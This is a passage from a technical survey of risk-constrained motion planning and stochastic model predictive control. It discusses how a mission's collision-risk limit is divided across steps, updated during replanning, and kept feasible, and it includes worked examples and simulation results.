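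| No obstacle | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| One obstacle | 0.35 | 9.20 | 4.90 | 224 |

The times come from a single run of five or six planning steps per case, so they are a rough guide. The 1/κ form was over 600 times faster than the separate search when an obstacle was present, but only about 4.5 times faster without one. The vehicle model uses steps of 0.1 time units. If the unit is a second, even the fastest form takes about three times as long as the step allows.

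The approximation also becomes more cautious at small risks. For the 1/κ form, Barbosa and Löfberg fit 0.6406 · ε^0.1012 + 2.6874 · ε. (Their table lists the first two constants in the opposite order, but only this order matches the Gaussian quantile.) The approximate multiplier is 3.11 instead of the exact 3.09 at ε = 0.1%, 3.96 instead of 3.72 at 0.01%, and 5.0 instead of 4.26 at 0.001%. For a long mission with a strict risk limit, this added caution could therefore outweigh the benefit of dividing the risk better.

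The effect of feedback on cost was less obvious. In one test, the acceptable law with the highest cost had the smallest gains of the laws Barbosa and Löfberg examined. Weak feedback leaves most of the disturbance uncorrected, so the planned commands must be larger to keep the path clear of the boundaries.

### How much of the allowance a plan uses

Pilipovsky and Tsiotras tested iterative allocation on a simulated spacecraft that docks with another within 15 four-second steps. The spacecraft has to stay inside a region visible from the target, with total risk limited to Δ = 3%. They report that the true risk was 1.23% with equal shares and 2.998% with iterative allocation, which raised it mostly by giving more risk to the two boundaries nearest the path. Two stochastic MPC methods with equal shares had risks of 1.13% and 0.11%.

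The reported 2.998% is suspiciously close to the limit. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras define it as the probability of at least one violation, but that probability would be about 2.96% if violations at different steps were independent and the risk were spread over many steps. It should be lower still because a spacecraft that has drifted towards a boundary is likely to be near it four seconds later. The reported number may therefore be the sum of the step risks. If so, the plan used up its allowed risk under the union bound, but its true risk was lower.

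The cost also fell only slightly, even though the reported risk more than doubled. This fits the two-step example, in which changing a Gaussian allocation changed the margins only a little. A designer who gets almost the same cost with equal shares may prefer the lower risk, since using the full allowance is not an advantage in itself.

### Overlap that allocation cannot remove

Even with the best division, the union bound somewhat overestimates the mission's risk, because it counts a run once for every step at which the run breaks a constraint. Ono and colleagues expect this overcounting to be small in most problems, because a collision at one step does not usually imply collisions at others.

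Whether that holds depends on the step length. For example, suppose a vehicle without feedback drifts randomly sideways for 16 seconds, with a standard deviation that grows to 0.2 m. The planned path stays 0.47 m from the wall, so 1% of runs end beyond the wall. A run that touches the wall is equally likely to end on either side of it, so the chance of touching the wall at some point during the run is exactly twice that, or 2%. The next table gives the sum of the risks at evenly spaced checks.

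| Number of checks | Sum of the risks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05% |
| 16 | 3.9% |
| 160 | 34% |
| 1,600 | 339% |

With two checks, the sum is below the true risk because the vehicle can cross the wall and return between them, but with many checks the sum counts the same crossing repeatedly. Under a 5% limit, a planner would accept this path with 16 checks and reject it with 160.

In *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015), Janson, Schmerling and Pavone prove that on any fixed path with Gaussian errors, the sum of the waypoints' collision risks grows without limit as waypoints are added. Every point on the path has a collision risk of at least some positive number e, so the sum over k waypoints is at least k · e. Treating the waypoints as independent instead gives an estimate of at least 1 − (1 − e)^k, which approaches 100% as k grows. With enough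 waypoints, a planner using either method rejects every path.

In one test, a simulated robot moved among obstacles in a plane, and the planner chose paths with a true collision risk of about 1%. Adding the waypoint risks gave an average estimate of 22.7%, and assuming independence gave 20.4%. A third method, which accounts for whether the robot was safe at earlier waypoints, gave a much closer estimate of 2.0%, but it relies on a Gaussian approximation and may underestimate the risk.

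Overestimating the risk twentyfold need not make a plan much worse. Janson and colleagues point out that reducing a Gaussian tail risk from 0.1% to 0.01% widens the margin by only about 20%. A plan becomes much worse when the wider margin blocks its route. In another of their tests, three different routes were best depending on the risk limit, which ranged from 1% to 20%, so a planner that overestimated the risk could take a long detour or find no path.

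Their own planner avoids summing the risks of individual steps. It enlarges all obstacles by the same factor, finds a path, and estimates the collision probability by simulating the whole path with feedback. It then adjusts the factor until the estimate matches the limit. This avoids counting overlapping risks more than once, but the planner can no longer choose to allow more risk at a corner than on a straight section. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows that dynamic programming can handle the joint constraint directly by adding information to the state.

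### Counting only new exits

Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, keep a sum over time but change what it counts. A run can leave the safe region for the first time only once. The mission risk is therefore exactly the sum, over all time intervals, of the probability that the first exit happens in that interval. These probabilities are hard to compute because they depend on the whole history of the run. Frey and colleagues replace them with a simpler quantity:

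P(the vehicle is safe at the start of the interval and leaves during it).

A vehicle that crosses the wall and stays beyond it adds to this sum once, however short the intervals are. The sum also includes vehicles that cross and return between one check and the next.

To compute each term, Frey and colleagues treat the drift and the noise as constant within an interval. In the simplest case, without drift, a vehicle at distance d from the wall crosses it during an interval of length h with probability

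2Φ(−d / (s√h)),

where s is the standard deviation of the movement towards or away from the wall over one unit of time. The factor of 2 has the same origin as in the 16-second example. The planner averages this probability over the safe positions at the start of the interval. Frey and colleagues use a longer formula when there is drift, and add the results for all the constraints. Because the total is still a sum over time, a planner could divide Δ among the intervals much as it would among steps.

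The correction can still count a vehicle more than once if it leaves, returns and leaves again. For the randomly drifting vehicle above, the sum therefore keeps growing as the steps get shorter, but steps 100 times shorter increase it only about tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Rapid repeated crossings are rarer for most vehicles, which move more smoothly because disturbances act on their speed or acceleration.

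Frey and colleagues compared the estimates with 1,000 simulated runs of each plan, for a car with noisy motion and sensors. They used 100 plans made without considering risk and 50 that their planner had optimised under a 10% limit.

| | Plans that ignored risk | Plans with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average simulated risk | 26.5% | 3.2% |
| Median error, sum of step risks | 948% | 1,162% |
| Median error, new exits only | 32% | 41% |
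| Share of plans where the new-exit estimate was safe | 92% | 86% |

In the last row, an estimate counts as safe if it is above the simulated risk or within 5% of it. Computing the estimate took 0.32 seconds, compared with 0.034 seconds for the plain sum and 39 seconds for the simulation.

The new estimate is more accurate but has a weaker guarantee. The plain sum overestimated the risk in every trial, whereas the new estimate was too low by more than 5% in 14% of the plans with a risk limit. Frey and colleagues prove that the constant-drift model converges to the true process as the intervals shrink, under certain conditions, but at practical interval lengths it is an approximation. They also assume that the state is Gaussian and ignore a small term for jumps between intervals. A designer who uses the estimate to enforce Δ should therefore plan with a somewhat smaller limit and test the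 finished path separately.

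## Updating the remaining risk as the plan is carried out

A division of the mission's risk limit Δ among the steps of a plan applies only while the vehicle follows that plan. An MPC planner replaces the plan after every action, so it needs a rule for how much risk to allow in the next one. Huang and colleagues prove that the planner can exceed Δ many times over if it allows each plan a share of Δ proportional to the plan's length. For a mission of T steps and plans that each cover N steps, that share is ΔN/T, or Δ/T per step on average.

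### How a renewed limit overspends

The limit ΔN/T applies to a whole plan, so the planner may use all of it on the first step. After carrying out that step, the planner discards the rest of the plan and gets a new limit of ΔN/T, which it may again use entirely on the first step. Over T steps, the risks can add up to ΔN, which is N times the intended limit. For a 100-step mission with Δ = 1% and 20-step plans, each plan may take a risk of 0.2%. If every first step uses all of it, about 18% of missions fail.

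Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a racetrack that has two sharp curves. A car can take either curve safely at 70 mph. At 100 mph it has a 10% chance of crashing in the first curve, and at 90 mph it has a 10% chance of crashing in the second. The goal is to drive as fast as possible with at most a 10% chance of crashing over both curves. Here T = N = 2, so the limit for each plan is 10%.

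1. Before the first curve, the planner chooses 100 mph and then 70 mph, which uses the full 10%.
2. If the car survives, the planner plans again with a new limit of 10% and chooses 90 mph for the second curve.
3. The total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%.

Surviving a risk earns back very little of it. If the vehicle has already taken a risk r, the risk r′ of the rest of the mission must satisfy r + (1 − r)r′ ≤ Δ, which gives

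r′ ≤ (Δ − r) / (1 − r).

At the racetrack, Δ and r are both 10%, so the car can take no risk in the second curve. If the car had taken a 5% risk in the first curve, it could take 5.26% in the second, which is only 0.26 percentage points more than if its survival were not taken into account.

A renewed limit can also make a planner too cautious. If each plan puts its risk on the last step of the horizon, the planner never takes that risk, because it always replans before reaching that step.

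### A running budget

Huang and colleagues fix the overspending by keeping an account. Their planner enforces the interval risk bound ρ0 + δT introduced earlier, and it starts with a budget ρ equal to ρ0. At every step it does the following:

1. Look for the cheapest plan whose total risk over the next N steps is at most ρ. For each step, the total includes the chance of a collision at that step and the chance of a collision during an emergency stop that begins there.
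2. If such a plan exists, subtract both chances for the next step from ρ and carry out the first action.
3. If no such plan exists, brake, or stay put if the vehicle has already stopped.
4. Add δ to ρ and take in the new observation.

The planner counts the risk of an emergency stop against the budget in advance, so that if it finds no acceptable plan at the next step, it can brake without exceeding the budget. On the racetrack, with ρ0 = 10% and δ = 0, the budget is zero after the first curve, so the car takes the second curve at 70 mph.

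The proof works backwards from the end of the mission. It shows that whenever the planner finds a plan at step k with budget ρ_k, the chance of a collision between steps k and T is at most ρ_k + δ(T − k). Let c be the chance of a collision at the next step and s the chance of one during an emergency stop from there.

- After the subtraction, the budget is ρ_k − c − s. If the planner next finds a plan at some later step l, the budget has grown by δ(l − k) in the meantime.
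- If the claim holds at step l, the risk from there on is at most ρ_k − c − s + δ(l − k) + δ(T − l). This equals ρ_k − c − s + δ(T − k), whatever l is.
- Before step l, the vehicle can collide only at the next step or while braking, which adds at most c + s.

The sum is ρ_k + δ(T − k), as claimed. At k = 0 it is the interval risk bound.

The argument relies on the rule that a stationary vehicle counts as safe, even if something drives into it. That is defensible in a trailer yard but not on a motorway. The argument also requires the prediction model to be right, and that model treats the other vehicles as independent of the planner's own. Setting risk aside in advance also uses up more of the risk budget than necessary, because a truck that drives for 100 steps must allow for 100 emergency stops, most of which it never makes.

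In the first driving test, a simulated bus-sized vehicle passed another that was turning left at a T-junction. The risk limit was 1% for a 25-second drive, and the planners that replanned did so once a second.

| Planner | Collisions in 1,000 runs | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plans once | 7 | 24.68 |
| Renewed limit | 1 | 24.18 |
| Renewed limit with optimistic forecasts | 15 | 23.87 |
| Running budget | 10 | 24.02 |

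The optimistic planner assumes that its future observations will be the most likely ones, so it underestimates future uncertainty. The running-budget planner makes the same assumption for later steps but not for the next step or the emergency stop, so the proof still holds.

The collision counts are too small to support Huang and colleagues' conclusions that the running budget uses exactly the allowed risk and that only the optimistic planner breaks the limit. The running budget's ten collisions in 1,000 runs are consistent with a true risk anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and a planner with a true risk of exactly 1% would have 15 or more collisions in about 8% of such tests. The running budget's cost was only 0.6% lower than the renewed limit's, and it had ten collisions instead of one. The renewed limit did not exceed the total allowed risk here because the drive has only one risky event.

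The second test had three tractor-trailers, one of which would turn right with probability 70% and otherwise go straight. With a limit of 10⁻⁶, the objective being minimized was 9.6% lower with the running budget than with the renewed limit, so the method helps more when the limit is strict and the traffic is complicated. No planner had a collision in 1,000 runs. But a planner with a thousand times the allowed risk would have a 37% chance of the same result, so confidence in safety at this level has to come from the proof and the prediction model.

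On the real truck, the planner updated the speed 20 times a second and stayed within the risk budget. When the simulated oncoming vehicle turned, the truck used most of its risk budget at the turning point.

### Comparing each plan with the last one

Wang and Gros avoid the union bound by comparing each new policy with the one before it. Every policy in their method runs to the end of the mission.

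1. At the start, find a policy that completes the mission safely with probability at least S_0.
2. At each later step k, simulate the old policy from the current state and estimate q_k, its probability of completing the rest of the mission safely.
3. Choose the cheapest policy whose probability of doing so is at least γ_k · q_k, where γ_k is a fraction between 0 and 1 fixed in advance.
4. Carry out its first action.

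The probability that the whole mission is safe is then at least

S_0 · γ_1 · γ_2 · … · γ_(T−1).

To see why, let P_k be the mission's chance of success if the planner last updates its policy at step k. That update does not change what happens before step k. In every state the vehicle might reach by then, the new policy has at least γ_k times the old policy's chance of success. Averaging over those states gives P_k ≥ γ_k · P_(k−1), and repeating this from P_0 ≥ S_0 gives the product.

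The planner also always has an acceptable policy, because the old one succeeds with probability q_k, which is at least the required γ_k · q_k. This guarantee can fail in the sampled version that Wang and Gros use in practice, because that version requires the plan to be safe in thousands of random scenarios, and the old policy may fail in one of them.

The fractions determine how much safety the planner may trade for lower cost each time it replans. In Wang and Gros's numerical example, an 11-step mission has S_0 = 0.98 and ten fractions of 0.99, which guarantees a safety of 88.6%. In 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% succeeded, so the planner took about a hundredth of the risk it was allowed. They attribute this to the conservative sampling. In longer missions, the planner can trade little safety at each step. If a 100-step mission needs a safety of 99% and starts at 99.5%, each fraction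 must be about 0.99995.

Under this rule, the required safety depends on chance events, such as gusts. In the earlier example, the risk of a hit is 15% after the gust and 0.2% without it, or 0.94% overall. With γ_k = 1, a new policy may take the same risk in each case, which keeps the overall risk at 0.94% and within the mission limit. However, the planner need not reduce the 15% risk, even if slowing down would do so with little downside.

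The comparison also works when the planning horizon is shorter than the mission. *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (Bartos, Didier and colleagues, 2025) applies it to individual chance constraints and lets the planner optimise the feedback each time it replans. The old plan continues beyond the horizon with a fixed feedback law, so its risk is still available for comparison at every future step.

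For Gaussian disturbances, the rule becomes a condition on the safety margin. If a gust leaves the old plan with a clearance of 1.5 standard deviations at some future step, the new plan needs at least that much clearance there, which allows a risk of up to 6.7%. If the old plan's average path is already past the boundary, this condition is no longer convex, so Bartos and colleagues use a stricter one that keeps the spread in that direction unchanged and does not let the average path move further past the boundary. If the old plan's next command would itself break a limit, the required probability of meeting that limit drops to zero. The original constraints still hold when averaged over all disturbances, because such cases were part of the risk that the planner accepted at the start.

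### Adjusting the margin after violations

The methods so far need a model that predicts risk. A controller that runs for a long time can instead count its violations and adjust the margin. Oldewurtel, Sturzenegger and colleagues, in *Adaptively Constrained Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Closed-Loop Constraint Satisfaction*, start with a cautious margin from the scenario approach and then update it by

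new margin = old margin × (1 − (a − Y)/c),

where a is the allowed violation rate, Y is the fraction of steps so far with a violation, and c sets the speed of adjustment. The margin shrinks while violations are too rare and grows when they are too frequent. Keeping c above a stops it from falling below zero.

Suppose a = 10%, c = 0.7 and a heating controller starts with a margin of 1 °C. After four hours without a violation, the margin is 0.54 °C. A violation in the fifth hour raises Y to 20% and the margin to 0.62 °C. Over the next two hours, the margin grows to 0.72 °C even though there are no further violations, because Y is still above 10%.

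Oldewurtel and colleagues tested the method on a simulated building that should stay above 21 °C at least 90% of the time. The violation rate settled near 10% within the first few days of the 30-day simulation. When the limit was relaxed to 12 °C at night, the rate at first exceeded its target by more than half. The room was very unlikely to cool below 12 °C, so the controller shrank the margin after nights without violations. Updating the margin only when the constraint affected the plan removed most of the overshoot.

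Their argument for convergence assumes the heating is powerful enough to produce any desired chance of a violation at the next step. Even with this assumption, they do not prove convergence rigorously. In *Adaptive Relaxation based Non-Conservative Chance Constrained Stochastic MPC*, Ghosh, Cortes-Aguirre and colleagues (2024) prove convergence for a similar rule under a comparable assumption. Their controller loosens the limits on a battery's charge according to past violations and needs no model of the forecast errors. They say that in practice the method encourages convergence but cannot guarantee it.

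*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the risk level and leaves the margin to the data. At step t, the margin is the conformal quantile of past prediction errors at risk level ε_t. The update is

ε_(t+1) = ε_t + η(a − miss_t),

where η is a step size and miss_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With a = 10% and η = 0.05, each quiet step raises the level by 0.5 percentage points and each miss lowers it by 4.5.

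| Step | Risk level | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | Within the margin |
| 2 | 10.5% | Within the margin |
| 3 | 11.0% | Exceeds the margin |
| 4 | 6.5% | Within the margin |
| 5 | 7.0% | Exceeds the margin |
| 6 | 2.5% | Exceeds the margin |
| 7 | −2.0% | Within the margin, which is infinite |

At a level of zero or below, the margin is infinite, so no miss can occur and the level must rise again, which takes five steps in the table. The level therefore never falls below −4.5%. Adding up the updates shows that with these settings, n steps contain at most 0.1n + 2.9 misses. This bound holds for any sequence of errors, even if pedestrians change their behaviour in response to the vehicle, which would invalidate an ordinary conformal margin. But a vehicle cannot keep an infinite distance from a pedestrian. If the designer caps the margin, misses can occur while the level is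 negative, and the bound no longer holds.

Neither adaptive method limits the risk of a single mission. In 20 steps, the bound above permits four misses, while a mission limit restricts the chance of even one. If every 100-step mission had exactly one violation, the average rate would be 1% and the mission risk 100%. The methods also learn from violations and shrink the margin until violations happen. This is reasonable for room temperature, but if the methods were applied directly to collisions, the controller would move closer to the wall after every safe step until it hit. For collision avoidance, a designer should count harmless events as the violations, such as a pedestrian leaving the predicted region, and limit the risk of a collision separately.

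### Why the best plan can look wrong later

Under the running budget, the racing car takes the second curve at 70 mph. If the plan started at that curve with the same 10% limit, the car would take it at 90 mph. This is an example of *time inconsistency*, where the best plan at the start is no longer the best when the planner solves the same problem again from a later state.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses the standard example, which comes from a 1996 paper by Haviv. A process may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. With probability one half, it enters a mode in which it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the planner does. Otherwise it reaches a state y with two options. Option a pays $10 per step. Option b pays $20 per step but leads to bad states 10% of the time.

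At the start, option b gives an average of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, which exceeds the limit, so the plan must choose a. Once the process is in y, option b is within the limit and gives twice the reward. The plan rejects it only because of a mode that the process can no longer enter. Haviv considered this a violation of Bellman's principle that an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it reaches.

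Chong and colleagues reply that the policy is still optimal at y, but under a different limit. The uncontrolled mode contributes 10 percentage points to the average, which leaves 2.5 points for the cases that reach y. Because half of cases reach y, the limit there is 5%, and option b exceeds it.

The same calculation can also make a limit absurdly loose. In another of their examples, a person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time and has a tiny chance of winning the lottery. Suppose that chance is 1%, and that without a win, careful living means being broke 20% of the time. A winner could then squander everything and be broke forever, and the average would be only 20.8%, still within the limit. Similarly, a vehicle with a 1% mission limit could drive into the wall in any situation that arises in fewer than 1% of runs, if it took no other risks.

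Designers can respond to this in two ways. They can carry a modified limit forward, or they can set a limit for each state.

Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, carry the limit forward by treating the remaining allowance as part of the state. When the vehicle moves to a new state, the allowance changes by as much as the risk of the optimal policy does:

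new allowance = old allowance + risk from the new state − risk from the old state.

In the gust example with a 1% limit, the risk at the start is 0.94%. After the gust, the allowance is 1% + 15% − 0.94% = 15.06%. If there is no gust, the allowance is 0.26%. The average over both cases is still 1%, and the original plan remains optimal in each, so the planner can keep following it. The update makes the plan consistent but does not make the worst states safer, since the vehicle may still take a 15% risk after the gust.

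Risk can also be limited separately for each state. Samuelson and Yang (2018), in *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, limit the CVaR of the distance by which the system leaves its safe region, given the information available at each stage. A controller that meets these limits still meets them when it checks again later. They contrast this with *pre-commitment*, which means choosing the plan that looks best at the start and never revising it.

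Setting a limit for each state can leave the planner with no solution. If the vehicle has at least a 15% chance of hitting the wall whatever it does after the gust, no policy can meet a 1% limit in that state. Haviv's example has the same problem, because the uncontrolled mode always exceeds the 12.5% limit. Chong and colleagues propose limiting only the consequences of decisions, which exempts that mode and permits option b. The process then spends an average of 15% of its time in bad states. If a regulator had set the 12.5% limit, the operator would be breaking it, even if each decision looked sensible when it was made.

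If a plan keeps the probability of failure below 1% in every state the vehicle might reach next, it also keeps it below 1% at the start, because the probability at the start is an average of the later ones. This can fail for other risk measures. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to reach one of two states. In one, the loss is 10 with probability one third and −10 otherwise, and in the other it is always 0. At ε = 2/3, the CVaR is 0 in both states but 2.5 at the start, so a CVaR limit of zero rejects the plan at the start but would accept it in either later state. A limit on variance can even make it optimal to waste resources. In an example by Chow and Pavone, a process first costs 0 or 10 with equal probability and then another 10. If the variance must be below 25, the best plan deliberately wastes 10 when the first cost is 0, so that the total is always 20.

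### Whether to reuse unspent risk

A planner can have risk left over because it chose a safer action than it had to, or because it took a risk and no failure occurred. Under a mission limit, it can use the risk left over from safer actions later, as the proof for the running budget shows. When it took a risk and no failure occurred, it can reclaim only the small correction for having survived.

Risk left unused on other steps can be used on a step that needs it, just as with uneven allocation within a single plan. In a 100-step mission with a 1% risk limit and σ = 0.1 m, a vehicle that stays well clear of obstacles elsewhere can pass through one narrow gap with a margin of 0.23 m, instead of the 0.37 m required when every step gets an equal share of the risk.

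Saving the risk for the gap is safer than spreading it evenly when the disturbance model underestimates σ, because this error increases small tail probabilities by a larger factor. If the true σ is 20% larger than assumed, the risk at the gap rises from 1% to 2.6%. With the same error, a vehicle that plans for a 0.01% risk at each of 100 steps has a total risk of about 9% if violations are independent. Saving is worse when the model is wrong about the gap itself, for example because it omits a doorway from which people step out.

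The stronger objection is that a mission limit does not account for who bears the risk. A 1% risk at one gap is the same under a mission limit as a 0.01% risk at each of 100 places, but a person standing in the gap faces a hundred times the risk of someone at any one of those places. The lottery example has the same flaw, because a limit on the average does not limit what happens in a rare state. A designer can keep most of the benefit of saving by capping the risk of each state or manoeuvre as well as the mission total. With a cap of 0.2%, the vehicle needs a margin of 0.29 m at the gap, which is still 8 cm less than with equal shares.

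## Keeping the planning problem solvable

Suppose a gust leaves the vehicle 0.1 m from the wall. The vehicle can move at most 0.1 m sideways per step, and each step adds a random displacement with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Even if it steers as far away as it can, aiming for a distance of 0.2 m, it has a 2.3% risk of hitting the wall at the next step. If the risk limit is 0.05% per step, no plan meets it, and an MPC controller without a fallback has no command to send.

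The vehicle has not broken any constraint yet, but it is in one of the unlucky cases that a chance constraint permits, and these will occur if it operates for long enough. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, point out that unbounded disturbances almost surely push the state out of any bounded region eventually. A planner avoids this situation if it has *recursive feasibility*, meaning that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step.

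Some planning problems have no solution even at the start. The cause is then often in how the designer set up the problem.

### Diagnosing a problem with no plan

Suppose the planned path can be at most 1 m from the wall. The designer divides a 1% limit equally over 20 steps, so each step gets 0.05%, and each step adds an independent Gaussian displacement with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If the planner fixes all its commands in advance, the standard deviation at step 20 is 0.1 × √20 = 0.45 m and the margin is 1.47 m, so no plan exists. The designer can check for five causes in this order:

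1. The target may be unattainable. Feedback cannot correct a gust before it arrives, so even a perfect controller needs a margin of 3.29 × 0.1 = 0.33 m at every step. Here 1 m is available. With only 0.3 m, the designer would have to accept a step risk of at least 0.13%, reduce the noise or choose another route.
2. The predicted spread may grow because the plan ignores feedback. Without feedback, the margin passes 1 m at step 10. If the controller halves the error at each step, the standard deviation settles near 0.115 m and the margin at step 20 is about 0.38 m. This solves the problem, provided the vehicle can steer quickly enough to make the corrections.
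3. The tail bound may be loose. Cantelli's multiplier is 44.7 at this risk level, which would require a margin of 5.2 m even with feedback. A smaller multiplier needs evidence about the tail.
4. The allocation may be poor. Suppose an obstacle reduces the available distance to 0.35 m at one step. Equal shares require 0.38 m there, but a risk of 0.13% at that step makes the margin fit, and the margins at the other 19 steps grow by only 3 mm.
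5. The horizon may be too long. Dividing the same 1% over 2,000 steps raises the margin with feedback from 0.38 to 0.51 m.

Shortening the horizon can also hide a problem. With nine steps, even the plan without feedback fits, with a margin of 0.99 m, but only because the planner no longer checks the later steps. To prevent this, designers usually require the plan to end in a *terminal set*, a region from which a simple, known feedback law can keep meeting the constraints. If the 1% covers the whole mission, shortening the plan also doesn't justify allowing more risk per step.

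### Two ways to ensure that the next plan exists

Köhler, Geuss and Zeilinger (2023), in *On stochastic MPC formulations with closed-loop guarantees*, compare two designs that give linear systems recursive feasibility. Both split the true state into a *nominal state*, which moves as if there were no disturbances, and an error, which a fixed feedback law keeps small. The planner then applies safety margins to the nominal state. The designs use different margins, and only one of them resets the nominal state to the measured state before each new plan. The margins depend on two quantities:

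- q_i is the margin that covers the error accumulated over i steps with probability 1 − ε.
- a_i is the largest shift towards the constraint that one disturbance can still cause i steps after it first affects the state. Computing it requires a known bound on the disturbance.

*Robust-stochastic MPC* starts every plan from the measured state. The margin for a point i steps ahead is

q_1 + a_1 + a_2 + … + a_(i−1).

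The planner treats only one step's disturbance as random and assumes the worst for all the others. A next plan always exists because the planner can reuse the old one, dropping its first step and restarting the rest from the newly measured state. The latest disturbance shifts the point now i steps ahead by at most a_i. When that point was i + 1 steps ahead, its margin was larger by exactly a_i, so the shifted plan still satisfies the constraints with the new margins, whatever the disturbance was. Köhler and colleagues note that these are the smallest margins for which this argument always works.

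*Indirect-feedback MPC* comes from Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*. It sets the nominal state to the measured state once, at the start, and never resets it. Each new plan begins where the previous plan expected the nominal state to be. At time k, the margin for a point i steps ahead is

q_(k+i),

which levels off as the mission goes on. Measurements still influence the vehicle, because the feedback law acts on the error and the planner computes its cost from the measured state, but they do not enter the constraints. A gust cannot move the nominal state, so the rest of the old plan always remains acceptable, even if the disturbance has no upper limit.

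The error follows the same linear equation whatever commands the planner chooses, so its distribution is known in advance. The nominal state always stays at least the margin away from the constraint boundary, and the error exceeds that margin with probability at most ε, so the chance constraint holds.

The next table gives the margins in the first plan for the vehicle beside the wall, assuming that the feedback halves the error at each step and that no single displacement exceeds 0.4 m. The last column is for a combined scheme described below.

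| Steps ahead | Indirect-feedback | Robust-stochastic | Multi-step, M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 m | 0.33 m | 0.33 m |
| 2 | 0.37 m | 0.53 m | 0.37 m |
| 3 | 0.38 m | 0.63 m | 0.38 m |
| 5 | 0.38 m | 0.70 m | 0.45 m |
| Far ahead | 0.38 m | 0.73 m | 0.48 m |

### When each design is too cautious

Robust-stochastic MPC becomes too cautious when the worst case is much worse than the typical one. If the vehicle's displacements could reach 0.7 m instead of 0.4 m, the margin far ahead would be 1.03 m, and no plan would fit within 1 m of the wall. This would happen even if displacements that large almost never occurred.

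The method also loses its advantage when a disturbance affects the constrained quantity only after a delay. If a gust changes the speed first and the position one step later, q_1 is zero for a limit on position. All the remaining terms are worst cases, so the allowed risk has no effect on the margins.

Indirect-feedback MPC is too cautious when ε is close to zero. The two formulas then give nearly the same margins for a given number of steps, but the robust-stochastic planner restarts the step count at every measurement, so it can use the space left free when the latest gusts were mild. The indirect-feedback planner must keep the full margin for errors accumulated since the start, even when a measurement shows that the actual error is small.

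Later versions let the planner start from a point between the predicted and the measured state. Köhler and colleagues consider this an improvement, though still more cautious than robust-stochastic MPC when ε is very small. They expect Wang and Gros's rule, which compares each new policy with the previous one, to avoid this extra caution.

Köhler and colleagues also combine the two designs in *multi-step MPC*, which treats M disturbances as random and resets the nominal state every M steps. The margin is q_i up to step M and

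q_M + a_M + … + a_(i−1)

after that. With M = 1 the margins are those of robust-stochastic MPC, and with unlimited M they are those of indirect-feedback MPC.

They tested all three on a simulated system in which the command and the disturbance affect the position only through a chain of four integrations. The position had to stay at or below 0.1, and the disturbance was uniform between −4 and 4. In the first test, the controller held the position near zero and was allowed to violate the limit 30% of the time. In the second, it pushed the position as close to the limit as it could and was allowed to violate it 10% of the time. Each result comes from 1,000 runs of 300 steps, excluding the first 50 steps of each run.

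| | Robust-stochastic | Multi-step | Indirect-feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1: relative cost | 1.20 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Test 1: violations | 0.00% | 5.75% | 27.08% |
| Test 2: average distance from the limit | 0.0006 | 0.0041 | 0.0171 |
| Test 2: violations | 0.005% | 0.008% | 9.485% |

In the first test, the feedback law with the lowest cost needed less than the available space under indirect-feedback MPC, about 4 times that space under multi-step MPC with M = 35, and over 15 times under robust-stochastic MPC. Multi-step and robust-stochastic MPC therefore needed more aggressive feedback, which raised their cost. In the second test, robust-stochastic MPC stayed almost 30 times closer to the limit than indirect-feedback MPC and still violated it far less often, because it could correct its plan after each measurement.

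Köhler and colleagues chose these tests to expose each design's weakness, so the sizes of the gaps do not carry over to other systems. Multi-step MPC came second in both tests, with M = 35 in one and M = 2 in the other, so it is mainly useful to a designer who can try several values of M on the actual system.

### What the guarantee is worth after a gust

Both designs limit the violation probability to at most ε, but they calculate it from different states. Robust-stochastic MPC limits the probability at each step given the state one step earlier. Indirect-feedback MPC limits it given the state at the start of the mission, so the probability is an average over everything that might have happened since. Multi-step MPC uses a state that is at most M steps old.

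In one example, a vehicle's nominal path stays 0.38 m from the wall, and feedback halves the error at each step. Once the error has settled, the average risk is 0.05% per step. But the risk at the next step, given the vehicle's current position, is above 0.05% about 19% of the time. About once in 200 steps, the vehicle is 0.08 m from the wall or closer. At 0.08 m, the feedback law steers the vehicle toward 0.23 m, and the risk at the next step is 1.1%, more than 20 times the 0.05% limit. An indirect-feedback planner's constraints may still be satisfied, because the nominal state is 0.38 m from the wall.

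Fiacchini and colleagues object to planning from a fictitious state instead of the actual one. They give the analogy of a driver who had a low probability of a flat tire at the start of a journey and now has a puncture. The driver has to fix the tire, however unlikely the puncture was. They also see an inconsistency, because the planner would reject a dangerous state at the start of a mission but accepts the same state later.

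Hewing and colleagues defend limiting the average risk, arguing that limiting the predicted risk from every measured state can make the controller too cautious and often leaves it without a plan. Haviv's example of time inconsistency involves the same disagreement. The average is the right quantity for a fleet operator who wants to limit how often vehicles hit the wall, but limiting it doesn't guarantee a low risk for a passenger whose vehicle is already 8 cm from the wall. Robust-stochastic MPC does limit that passenger's risk, as long as no gust exceeds the assumed bound. If gusts have no upper limit, no method can keep the risk below ε from every state the vehicle might reach.

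A compromise is to plan from the measured state whenever the planning problem has a solution from that state. *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) proves that the chance constraints then hold, conditional on the most recent measured state from which the planner found a solution. After a severe gust, that state may be several steps old.

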